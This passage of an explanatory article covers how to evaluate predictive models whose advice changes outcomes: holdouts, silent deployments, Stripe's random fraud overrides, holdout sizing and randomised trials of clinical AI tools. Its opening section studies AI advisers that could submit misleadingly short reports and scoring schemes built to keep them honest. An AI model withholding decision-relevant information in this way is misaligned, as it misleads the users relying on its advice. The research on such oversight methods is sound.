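The old software is slightly better, with an average value of 7.6 against 7.45. If the adviser reports only a combined chance of failure, the company sees 30% for the old software and 25% for the new. Assuming that minor and major failures are equally likely, it values the old software at 7.1 and the new at about 7.8, so it wrongly chooses the new. If the adviser instead merges the top two outcomes, the report is still shorter, but the company correctly chooses the old software.

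Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can always make a single adviser give the simplest report that contains everything relevant. Such a rule would have to give the shortest possible report the top score whenever that report is enough. The adviser could then submit it in every case, and the user would not know what was missing.

One proposed solution is to ask for a second opinion. One adviser proposes a way of grouping the outcomes, and another may divide the groups further. Both have an incentive to keep the report simple, but if the extra detail changes the user's decision, the second adviser gains reward and the first loses it. In a longer version, the first adviser can then add more detail, and it cancels its loss if the user returns to the original decision. These rewards depend on how the user's decision changes, so the user doesn't need to see the outcome of any option,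 even the chosen one.

Hudson and colleagues tested the idea on tasks with known answers. In one, a model learned to reveal only the parts of an image that another model needed to recognise a handwritten digit. It revealed about 35 of the 784 pixels on average, and the other model was right more than 98.5% of the time. In another, Claude Opus 5 proposed tests to help a weaker model, which could not see the code, judge which of two programs was better. It supplied nearly 14 tests when simply asked for them. Telling it to act as if it were scored by the new rules led to fewer tests and more accurate judgements than ordinary requests for short, relevant lists.

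After training with these rewards, six of eight openly available models proposed fewer tests, and accuracy fell significantly in only one. But the forecasts in these experiments could not be dishonest, because the pixels and test results were facts. Hudson and colleagues also designed a version in which the advisers make the forecasts themselves, with the earlier zero-sum scoring to keep them honest, but they have proved only that it works in theory. Their proof, like the earlier ones, assumes that both advisers have the same beliefs.

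## What does withholding the advice in some cases reveal, and at what cost?

In the ward example, staff treated all 1,000 flagged patients, so the hospital could not tell a correct warning from a false alarm. It could find out by hiding the flag for a random 100 of them. These patients would be a *holdout*, a randomly chosen set of cases in which people don't receive the model's advice. If staff would not treat them without the flag, the number of events among them would depend on the risk without treatment, which was 40%, 10% or 5% in the three possible situations.

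| Risk without treatment | Expected events among the 100 | Range in about 95% of such holdouts | Effect on total events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 | 30–50 | 30 more |
| 10% | 10 | 4–16 | None |
| 5% | 5 | 1–9 | 5 fewer |

A count near 40 would show that the warnings were right, but treatment would have prevented about 30 of those events. A much lower count would show that the model overestimated the risk, but seven or eight events would be consistent with either a useless treatment or a harmful one. Hiding the flag for 400 patients would halve the margins of error, which is just enough to distinguish those two possibilities. But if the warnings were right, it would cause 120 extra events instead of 30. The number of extra events grows in proportion to the size of the holdout, while the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of that size.

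A holdout measures the risk under ordinary practice, in which staff may notice the danger and treat some patients without the model's help. In the earlier variant of the example, where staff would have treated a random half of the patients anyway, the hospital should expect about 25 events among the 100 instead of 40. That figure is right for judging what the flag adds, but it understates the risk to untreated patients.

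*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) stresses that the hospital also has to create the holdout deliberately. Patients whom staff chose not to treat after seeing the flag are no substitute, because staff may have had good reasons to think them safe. Staff may also learn what kind of patient the model flags and start treating similar patients in the holdout. One remedy is to have some staff care only for patients in the holdout and others only for patients with scores.

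### Four ways to withhold advice

A random holdout is one of several designs. They differ in who goes without the advice, and when.

| Design | Who goes without the advice | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent deployment | Everyone, before launch | Risk before the model affects care | Goes out of date |
| Temporary pause | Everyone, for a limited time | Risk during the pause | Other things may change at the same time |
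| Permanent random holdout | A random few, at all times | Current risk under ordinary practice | Some people always go without |
| Random overrides | A random few of the cases in which software would act | Outcomes that the software's action would hide | Deliberately lets some harm happen |

*Silent deployment* means running a model on live cases without showing its output to anyone who could act on it. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London did this for six months in 2024 with a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, the hospital stored predictions for 1,052 admissions, kept them hidden from clinicians, and then compared them with how long the children stayed.

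Testing a model silently, without doctors acting on its predictions, can reveal serious faults. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but only 0.50 in silent use. The developers found that the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the format of the images had all shifted. After they corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent tests. Successful treatment could not explain the original fall, as it might have if doctors had been acting on the predictions.

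The results of a silent test done before launch become less relevant as patients and treatments change. To repeat the test later, a hospital has to pause a system that staff already use. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the university paused them because nurses complained of too many alerts, so the pause was not meant as a test. It would have been a poor test anyway, because the pandemic could have caused any difference in outcomes between March and April.

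Pauses are also awkward to organise. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that an established service often has its own team, such as staff who phone patients after they go home. During a pause, the hospital would have to send the team away or find them other work. If the hospital instead chooses at random which patients to call, the team can make as many calls as before.

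A permanent random holdout avoids the problem of timing, because patients with and without the advice come from the same weeks. It can also show when a model has begun to go wrong. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) investigated how much randomising helps with this in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*. In their example, a model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, and doctors use the prediction to decide whom to book for a follow-up appointment. They considered randomising the appointments rather than the advice, which would measure risk with and without an appointment instead of risk under ordinary practice.

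With ordinary records, analysts have to assume that the data include everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. Most of the methods also need positivity (every kind of patient has some chance of each choice), which is more likely to fail when the model is accurate and doctors follow it closely. Randomising makes both conditions true by design. In simulations where the true risk suddenly rose, randomising sped up detection when the rise affected patients with an appointment, the less common choice, because it produced more of them. It slowed detection when the rise affected patients without one.

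Feng and colleagues also tried a method that checks whether predictions are too extreme for any group of patients. It detected problems sooner than the other methods that allowed for the doctors' choices, and worked about equally well with ordinary and randomised data. They judged it a reasonable option for monitoring this model without randomising. However, their simulated records contained everything that influenced the doctors, and a real hospital cannot verify that its own records do.

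### Stripe's random overrides

Some models act without human approval. Stripe, which processes online payments, gives each payment a fraud score and blocks those with high scores. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a talk by Manapat, then a manager at Stripe, describes what happens when such a company retrains its model a year after launch. The new model looks much worse than the old one, although the method and the amount of data are the same. Fraudsters may have adapted, but Manapat attributes most of the decline to the old model, which had blocked the payments that the new one needed to learn from.

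Stripe responded by letting some of these payments through. In the simplest version, the software allows every payment with a score below 50 and a random 5% of those above. Manapat illustrates this with invented figures for a million payments.

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Payments allowed | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Frauds among those allowed | 10,000 | 4,000 |
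| Estimated frauds among all payments | 10,000 | 80,000 |

Each high-scoring payment that the software allows stands for 20 such payments, so the 4,000 frauds among them imply about 80,000 frauds above the cut-off. The company can estimate that 80% of the payments above the cut-off are fraudulent, and that the cut-off catches 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Without the overrides, it would have seen only the 10,000 frauds that the model missed. When it trains the next model, it gives each overridden payment a weight of 20 and every other allowed payment a weight of 1.

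In this example, withholding the advice lets through 4,000 extra frauds, 40% more than the model would have let through by mistake. Allowing a uniform 5% also loses much of the money on payments where there is little to learn. A payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, while one with a score of 51 could easily be honest. Manapat therefore recommends allowing many payments just above the cut-off and progressively fewer at higher scores. His illustrative rates are 30% at a score of 55 and 20% at 65, falling to perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at 100.

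He calls the money available for this a "reversal budget". A company might, for example, deliberately allow $10,000 of fraud a month, and the falling rates concentrate that spending on the payments whose outcomes are hardest to predict.

The company has to weight each payment that got through by dividing one by its chance of getting through, so a payment with a 20% chance counts as five payments and one with a 1% chance counts as 100. The doctor made the same correction in the earlier scheme for keeping an adviser honest, by dividing each penalty by the probability of the treatment. With these weights, the company can use its records to estimate what would happen with a different cut-off. It can also test any number of new models on the same records, whereas an ordinary live comparison covers only the models it puts into use.

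Low override rates make the estimates unstable. When Stripe calculated its model's accuracy over the previous 90 days, the figures fluctuated, which Manapat traced to payments with very large weights. If one in 10,000 payments with a score of 100 is allowed through, that payment counts as 10,000, and the estimate jumps when the payment enters the 90-day window and again when it leaves. A company can avoid this by allowing more high-scoring payments, but that also allows more fraud.

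The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. A fraudster whose card fails may try it ten times in a row, so Manapat advises making one decision to allow or block the whole session instead of deciding on each attempt. Overrides recover only the outcomes that blocking hid, so they miss the unreported and late-reported frauds that made up most of the missing labels in Dhama's example.

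### How large should a holdout be?

Liley and colleagues, who showed how retraining on treated patients misleads, had briefly suggested training each new score on a holdout instead. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, a group that includes Liley, worked out how many people to hold out. Let N be the number of people in one cycle of updating, and n the number who go without a score so that analysts can train the next one on them. The expected total cost is

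ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Here k₁ is the average cost per person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost per person with a score trained on n people. The cost could be a number of events, a sum of money or a combination of harms. A larger holdout leaves more people without a score but gives everyone else a better one. If each additional person improves the score by less than the one before, and a good enough score is better than none, the holdout has a single best size.

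Suppose that, compared with a perfect score, having no score leads to 0.3 extra events per patient, and a score trained on n patients leads to 30/n. For 10,000 patients, the total numbers of extra events are as follows.

| Patients held out | Extra events in the holdout | Extra events among the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 150 | 570 | 720 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 270 | 570 |
| 1,500 | 450 | 170 | 620 |
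| 2,000 | 600 | 120 | 720 |

The best holdout size is 1,000 patients. A holdout 500 too small adds 150 events, while one 500 too large adds 50, so Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring on the large side. With four times as many patients in total, the best holdout would be only twice as large, and the share of patients who go without the score would fall from 10% to 5%. In general, if the score's squared error is proportional to 1/n, where n is the holdout size, and the time between updates is fixed, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the total number of patients, N.

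Risks also drift between updates, and an ageing score affects everyone who relies on it. A larger population therefore justifies more frequent updates. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total cost above that of a perfect score can grow as slowly as N to the power 2/3, where N is now the number of people per year. To achieve this, the number of updates per year and the number of people held out for each must both grow in proportion to N^(1/3). Three costs then grow at the same rate:

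- the cost to people in the holdouts, which is proportional to N^(1/3) × N^(1/3);
- the cost of errors from training on a limited sample, which is proportional to N divided by N^(1/3);
- the cost of drift between updates, which is also proportional to N divided by N^(1/3).

With eight times as many people, the total cost is four times as large, so the cost per person halves. The total cost grows at least in proportion to the number of people if analysts never update the score, retrain it on people whose care it has influenced, or use any other method that leaves a lasting average error. The proof assumes that risks change gradually, that a more accurate score leads to better care, and that analysts can't work out the risk under ordinary practice in some other way, such as from detailed records of treatment.

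Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied the cost formula to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure in pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks of its own, so doctors use a score to decide who should take it. The calculation is for a region with 80,000 pregnancies a year that replaces its score every five years, so N is 400,000. Doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women they judge to be at highest risk. The cost is the number of pre-eclampsia cases.

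One estimation method, which assumes a particular formula for how the score improves with more data, put the best holdout at 10,271 women, or 2.6% (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438). A more flexible method put it at 13,313 women. The choice between the two sizes hardly matters, because the expected numbers of cases over five years were 8,172 and 8,164.

The paper gives two rates of pre-eclampsia without the score, 2.2% and 2.35%. At these rates, a region without the score would have 8,800 or 9,400 cases. The 10,271 women in the holdout would have about 17 to 32 more cases than if their doctors had used the score. These figures illustrate the method and are not a recommendation, because the researchers lacked the original patient data and used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with the size of the holdout.

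### Measuring accuracy with both halves of a trial

People held out may miss a benefit, so analysts want to learn as much as possible from each case. In a randomised trial of a treatment, analysts can use the control group to check how well a model predicts the risk without that treatment. They usually leave the treatment group out of this check because treatment changed its outcomes. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens looked for a way to use both groups.

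Simply averaging the AUCs of the two groups can lead a hospital to choose the wrong model. Suppose a trial has three equally common kinds of patients and treats a random half of all its patients.

| Kind of patient | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% |
| B | 40% | 40% |
| C | 10% | 10% |

Model 1 correctly ranks the untreated risks as A, B, C. Model 2 ranks them as B, A, C.

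| | AUC in control group | AUC in treatment group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Model 2 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Model 1 is better at predicting the risk without treatment, but the average favours model 2, which gives its highest scores to patients whom treatment does not help. Treatment saved many patients of kind A, so model 1's high scores for them look like mistakes.

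Chen and colleagues derive the exact condition for this error. Let σ (sigma) be the covariance between a model's ranking of patients and the change in risk that treatment causes. It is higher for models that give high scores to patients who benefit less. The average picks the wrong model if

gap in average AUC < β × gap in σ

where both gaps are the favoured model's value minus the other's. Here β (beta) is the share of patients who receive treatment, divided by μ(1 − μ), and μ (mu) is the event rate among them. In the example, β is 0.5/(0.2 × 0.8), or about 3.1, and the gap in σ is 0.044. Their product is 0.14, which is larger than the gap of 0.08 in average AUC, so the choice is wrong. If the event is rare among treated patients, β is large and the error is more likely.

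Their solution, *nuisance parameter weighting*, corrects the treatment group in two ways and averages the results. The first uses the control group to estimate each treated patient's risk without treatment. A treated patient of kind A, with an estimated risk of 50%, then counts as half an event and half a non-event, whatever happened to that patient. The second keeps the recorded outcome and adds the share of an event that treatment probably prevented, which is 0.4 for each patient of kind A. If the estimates are right, both corrections recover the AUC that the treatment group would have had without treatment.

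Chen and colleagues tried this on a trial at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, which telephoned a random 58% of patients after they went home. The hospital wanted to know whether a newer model predicted readmission better than the index it already used. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, analysts needed data on more than 1,000 patients using only the control group, but only 200 using the new weighting.

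That fivefold gain may overstate the benefit. Simple averaging, which is biased, also needed only about 500 patients, so needing fewer patients doesn't show that a method is accurate. The weights also depend on risk and treatment effect, which are hard to estimate from 200 patients. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence of accuracy from a trial they simulated with data on urinary infections. Laboratories had tested each infection for resistance to both antibiotics being compared, so the correct ranking of the models was known. With 1,000 patients or fewer, the new weighting ranked models more accurately than the control group alone, while simple averaging ranked them less accurately.

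### Is it wrong to withhold a warning?

In 2014, officials at New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development proposed a silent test of a model that predicts child abuse. They wanted to score all 60,000 children born in a year and observe for two years whether the predictions came true (RNZ, *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'*, 2015). The minister, Anne Tolley, stopped the plan and wrote on the briefing paper, "not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats" (Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, *Governing by Algorithm*, 2022).

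Tolley understood the plan to mean withholding services from children at risk, which the ministry had not intended. Tim Dare, an ethicist who had reviewed the model for the ministry, replied that the children would have received exactly the same services without the study. But Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the model's development, also objected to waiting and watching. She said that if a child was seriously harmed, officials would have to explain that they had known of the high risk since birth.

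Dare compared the study with having no model, and Vaithianathan compared it with acting on the scores. Both comparisons are fair. Officials could have met part of her objection by recording the data at birth and calculating the scores only after two years, so nobody would have had a warning to ignore. In the pre-eclampsia proposal, too, nobody calculates a score for women in the holdout. This doesn't give anyone more help, but staff don't have to stand by knowing that a particular person is at risk.

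Vaithianathan also doubted that researchers would learn more from the study than from old records, and the ministry then tested the model on historical data. But the kidney model's AUC fell to 0.50 in silent use, which suggests that old records are not always enough.

People usually defend withholding a warning by saying that nobody yet knows whether it helps. The New Zealand model had an AUC of 0.76 in its first test, so it would have flagged many families in which no abuse would occur, and Vaithianathan herself warned of stigma. On the ward, if the treatment doubles the risk, patients whose flag is withheld are better off. A hospital that gives everyone the warning is also running an experiment, but it can learn very little from it.

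This defence weakens as evidence accumulates. If 40 of the first 100 patients whose flag is withheld have a dangerous drop in blood pressure, compared with 10% of the others, the hospital can no longer say that the flag's value is unproven. It could set a limit in advance and end the holdout once the difference is clear. A permanent holdout needs another justification. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that if no patients are held out, later scores will be wrong for everyone, which may cause more harm in total than the holdout does.

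That argument requires some patients to accept a risk for the benefit of others. Choosing them at random spreads the risk fairly, but it does not give them a say. In the Michigan trial, the university's review board classed the study as an improvement to an existing service and waived consent. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider holdouts easier to accept when the harm is minor and ordinary care already catches most cases, as with tooth decay. A hospital could also use Stripe's method and withhold flags mainly for patients just above the cut-off. This would spare the patients in most danger, but the hospital would learn least about the flags for those patients, which are the most important ones to check.

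### Rare, irreversible and society-wide events

A holdout reveals little when the event is rare. If an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in each case where the warning is withheld, there is a 37% chance that it will never happen in a holdout of 10,000 cases. It would take about 30,000 cases without an event to show, with 95% confidence, that the risk was below 1 in 10,000. Card networks have that many cases, but operators of chemical plants or dams do not.

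A holdout is hard to justify when the harm it risks is irreversible. A hospital can end one as soon as the results look bad, but that doesn't help patients who have already died. If a harm must not be risked even once, k₁ in the cost formula is infinite, and the best holdout has no one in it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that people in this position have to make do with a less accurate score.

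Some warnings concern a whole society, so there are no separate cases from which to withhold them. A government can't hide a pandemic warning from a random tenth of the population, because people talk to each other. Even if it could, the people who stayed at home would protect those who hadn't heard the warning. Researchers can sometimes handle such spillovers by randomising whole towns, but this works only if the effects stay within each town. Infections and bank runs spread further, and companies shared Y2K software patches across national borders.

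A government could instead decide at random whether to publish each warning, as in the counterfactual oracle described earlier. A single hidden warning would reveal very little. If it gave a 40% chance of a banking crisis and no crisis followed, it could still have been right, since it implied a 60% chance of no crisis. The government would need many hidden forecasts of similar events to judge such warnings. With one forecast a year and a 1% chance of hiding each, it would wait 100 years on average for the first hidden forecast.

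## What do randomised trials of AI advice show?

A hospital can use a holdout to learn how patients fare without a model's advice. In a randomised trial, researchers compare such patients with others whose staff receive the advice, to measure its effect. They usually compare the whole of each group, whether or not staff followed the advice. This *intention-to-treat* comparison gives the average effect of the advice as staff use it in practice.

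Suppose the hospital in the ward example shows staff the flag for a random 500 of its 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40% of patients have a dangerous drop in blood pressure, and treatment prevents three quarters of these drops. If staff treat every patient whose flag they see, 10% of those patients have a drop, so the advice lowers the rate by 30 percentage points. If staff act on a random half of the flags they see, the rate is 25% and the advice lowers it by only 15 points, even though the model and the treatment are as good as before.

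A hospital deciding whether to buy the model needs this figure, because its own staff will ignore some flags too. But the figure doesn't show whether each flag was right. An effect of zero could mean that the flags were wrong, that staff ignored them, that the treatment doesn't work or that staff would have treated the same patients anyway. Comparing only the flags that staff acted on with the hidden ones wouldn't show which explanation is right, because staff choose which flags to act on.

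*A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (Bailey et al., 2013) found that accurate warnings had no measurable benefit. Of the patients on general wards who set off the alert, 10.4% died, compared with 1.2% of the others. But telling a nurse about the alert did not change how many of the flagged patients died or went to intensive care.

### Patients, clinicians or clinics

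Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has hosted two large studies of a tool called AI Consult. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. AI Consult uses GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to check their notes as they type, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Yellow offers optional advice, and red warns of a serious problem.

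Researchers could assign such a tool at random to patients, clinicians or whole clinics. If they assigned it to patients, each clinician would see some patients with the tool and some without, and could apply what they learned from it to both. This *contamination* makes the groups more alike and hides part of the effect. It is a real danger with AI Consult, because clinicians evidently learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool pointed them out. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of visits in which the tool's first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the signals, but stayed at 45–50% among those who could not.

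Assigning the tool to clinicians or clinics reduces contamination but makes each patient less informative, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. The number of patients must grow by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of patients per clinician or clinic, and r measures how similar their outcomes are. The researchers in the later of the two studies, a trial with 9,347 patients in its main analysis, planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies that r is about 0.0056. The table uses that value for all three designs, although r could differ for clinics.

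| Tool assigned to | Number of units | Patients per unit | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,347 | 1 | 1 | 9,347 |
| Clinicians | 103 | 91 | 1.5 | 6,200 |
| Clinics | 16 | 584 | 4.3 | 2,200 |

Contamination also increases the number of patients needed. If a share c of the benefit leaks into the group without the tool, researchers need 1/(1 − c)² times as many patients, so a leak of 18% increases the sample size by about as much as a design effect of 1.5. On these figures, assigning clinics instead of clinicians would reduce the number of patients needed only if more than about 40% of the benefit leaked between colleagues. But extra patients make up only for the lost precision, and a contaminated trial of any size still underestimates the benefit.

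### The AI Consult trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, giving AI Consult to 52 of them. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Their main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Two family doctors from a panel of six reviewed each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in, and a third decided if they disagreed.

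Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, though this difference was not statistically significant. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of the outcome with AI Consult.

| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
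|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55–1.08 |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.77 | 0.30–1.94 |
| Appropriate diagnosis recorded | 1.74 | 1.28–2.36 |
| Comprehensive notes | 1.68 | 1.24–2.27 |
| Appropriate treatment plan recorded | 1.71 | 1.25–2.34 |

The raw results can favour one group and the adjusted results the other because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients with the tool and 24 without, while another had 90 and 585. Suppose the tool cuts failures from 4% to 3% at one clinic and from 2% to 1.5% at another. If 800 of the first clinic's 1,000 patients have the tool, but only 200 of the second's 1,000 do, there will be 27 failures per 1,000 patients with the tool and 24 per 1,000 without. The tool looks harmful because most of the patients with it attended the clinic with the higher failure rate.

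In the trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, though each was very uncertain. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 failures prevented to one caused. The adjusted estimate is the better guide, but it is compatible with no benefit.

The doctors on the panel also reviewed 1,000 cases with a red alert. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92%, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in the rest. The panel considered 72% of these responses unjustified, so the tool could probably do more than the trial showed if clinicians used it well.

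An independent review linked none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to AI Consult. That is reassuring about obvious harm, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harm. The confidence interval for hospital admission or death includes a near doubling of the odds.

### Better decisions and similar outcomes

Korom and colleagues studied the tool earlier in 2025, across 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics. Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians at each clinic to use the tool, so this comparison was randomised too, although Korom and colleagues describe it as a quality improvement study. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7–24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7–18%).

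Those figures come from the last seven weeks. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left serious alerts unresolved almost as often as clinicians in the other group, for whom Penda ran the tool without showing them the alerts. Penda then coached the clinicians with the tool and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of their visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to about 20%, half the rate in the other group. Treatment errors had fallen by only 4% in the first month, which could have been due to chance. The later result therefore reflects both the tool and Penda's efforts to get clinicians to use it.

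Patients' reports showed no clear difference. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Penda got answers from fewer than 40% of patients, so this is weak evidence either way.

A tool can reduce errors without visibly improving outcomes, because most errors in primary care do no lasting harm. In University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out that many of the conditions get better with little treatment. In the 2025 study, the tool prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 18 of those errors would have made a treatment fail, the tool would prevent only four failures per 1,000 patients.

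Some outcomes may look worse when care improves. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medication later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medication. Patients may have wanted drugs they didn't need. A clinic that judged its advice by how many patients went elsewhere could wrongly conclude that inappropriate prescriptions helped patients.

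The ratings may also exaggerate how much care improved. In both studies, doctors rated written notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. In the later trial, clinicians could copy its suggestions into the record. When Korom and colleagues used another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, to rate the notes, its ratings showed 21.5% fewer treatment errors, a larger reduction than in the doctors' ratings. The researchers suggest this may be because a language model had also checked the notes as clinicians wrote them. The trial found no clear change in several specific decisions, such as whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics, but these comparisons included few patients. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about $0.15 per patient, which suggests that some behaviour changed as well as the notes.

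OpenAI funded the 2025 study, and several of the researchers were its employees. The Gates Foundation paid for the later trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help but had no part in the design or analysis.

### How many patients would settle the question?

Four fewer failures per 1,000 patients would lower the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.6%. For an 80% chance of detecting such a fall at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is about

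n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The top of the fraction is 0.0196 + 0.0157, or 0.0353, and the bottom is 0.004², or 0.000016. The answer is about 17,300 patients per group. This assumes that patients are independent, so researchers who randomise clinicians must multiply it by the design effect.

| Fall in failure rate | Patients per group, if independent | Total in both groups, with a design effect of 1.5 |
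|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 6,900 |
| 2.0% to 1.6% | 17,300 | 52,000 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,100 | 219,000 |

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect whether AI Consult halved the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. With the number of patients they analysed, they had only about a one in five chance of detecting a fall to 1.6%. Bilal Mateen, who worked on the trial, says a meaningful result would need about 139,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). The exact number depends on how small a benefit is worth detecting, and even a very small benefit might be worth detecting at a cost of four cents per patient.

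### Automated alerts in hospitals

Trials in hospitals can measure more serious outcomes, but alerts there have had mixed results. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, tested an alert for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in 2,208 patients who had developed it in hospital. The alert came with recommended measures. Doctors recorded more diagnoses and intervened more often, but patients' kidney function and other outcomes were no better. Every patient had the condition, so false alarms can't explain this result, and the extra care apparently did not help.

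The CONCERN Early Warning System calculates a risk score every hour from signs that nurses are worried, such as how often and when they check a patient, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. A trial of the system, reported in NEJM Journal Watch, randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In units with the system, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

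### A risk score for judges

Researchers can follow up patients in both groups of a medical trial, but when advice influences who goes free, some outcomes stay hidden even if a court randomises the advice. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw a risk score and a recommendation either to release the defendant without payment or to require cash bail. Defendants who can't pay bail stay in jail.

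The court sees a judge's mistake when someone released without payment misses court or commits a crime, but not when someone given cash bail would have done neither without it. Randomising whether the judge sees the score shows whether the score makes these hidden mistakes more or less common, although it doesn't reveal the mistakes themselves. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 cases in each group.

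| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without payment, behaved well | 600 | 610 |
| Released without payment, behaved badly | 150 | 130 |
| Cash bail required | 250 | 260 |
| Of these, would have behaved well without it | 10–250 | 0–240 |

Because the court assigned the cases at random, about the same number of defendants in each group would behave well if released without payment. In the group with the score, the judge released ten more of these defendants without payment, so ten fewer must have faced needless cash bail. We know this difference even though the number of needless bail orders without the score could be anywhere from 10 to 250. In this example, the score prevents 20 visible mistakes and 10 hidden ones.

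This reasoning requires that the score affect defendants only through the judge's decision. It would fail if, for example, a judge told defendants their scores and this changed how they behaved. It would also fail if the judge's decision in one case depended on whether earlier cases came with a score, which is the same contamination problem as in the clinics.

The real score made little difference. Judges required cash bail in 25% of cases without it and 26% with it, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake. They also studied what would happen if the court simply followed the recommendations. Because no group of defendants had been treated that way, they could generally calculate only a range of possible results. The range was still narrow enough to show that more people would face needless cash bail, partly because the score often recommended it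 for people whom judges released and who then behaved well. The analysis used interim data, and they present it as a demonstration of the method.

### Varying the prediction itself

These trials vary whether people receive the advice, but researchers can also vary what the advice says. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test for whether predictions influence outcomes. The test randomly assigns each case one of two predictions, such as "high risk" or "low risk", and compares the outcomes. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to attribute to chance must come from the predictions. In ordinary use, such a difference could also arise because people with high and low predictions differ from the start.

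They also estimate how many cases each prediction needs. If a and b are the event rates after the two predictions,

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

On the ward, "high risk" patients would receive treatment and have an event rate of 10%, while "low risk" patients would go untreated and have a rate of 40%. The formula gives 16 patients per group. For rates of 2.0% and 1.6%, it gives about 8,500, which is about half the 17,300 calculated earlier. The figure is lower because N is the size at which a typical result just reaches significance, so a test of that size would miss a real effect about half the time.

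If researchers can collect only a limited number of cases, some effects will be too small to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl call these *regions of indistinguishability*. They illustrate this with data from a fashion website that placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. In the full data, position affected clicks on the men's recommendations but not detectably on the women's. With samples of 100,000, the test found the effect for men only about half the time. The example shows how the test performs on real data, but not that any model influences the outcomes it predicts, because an item's position isn't really a prediction.

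The test can also miss large effects that cancel out, as when a warning helps some patients and harms others equally. So a negative result doesn't rule out influence, although a positive result is evidence of it.

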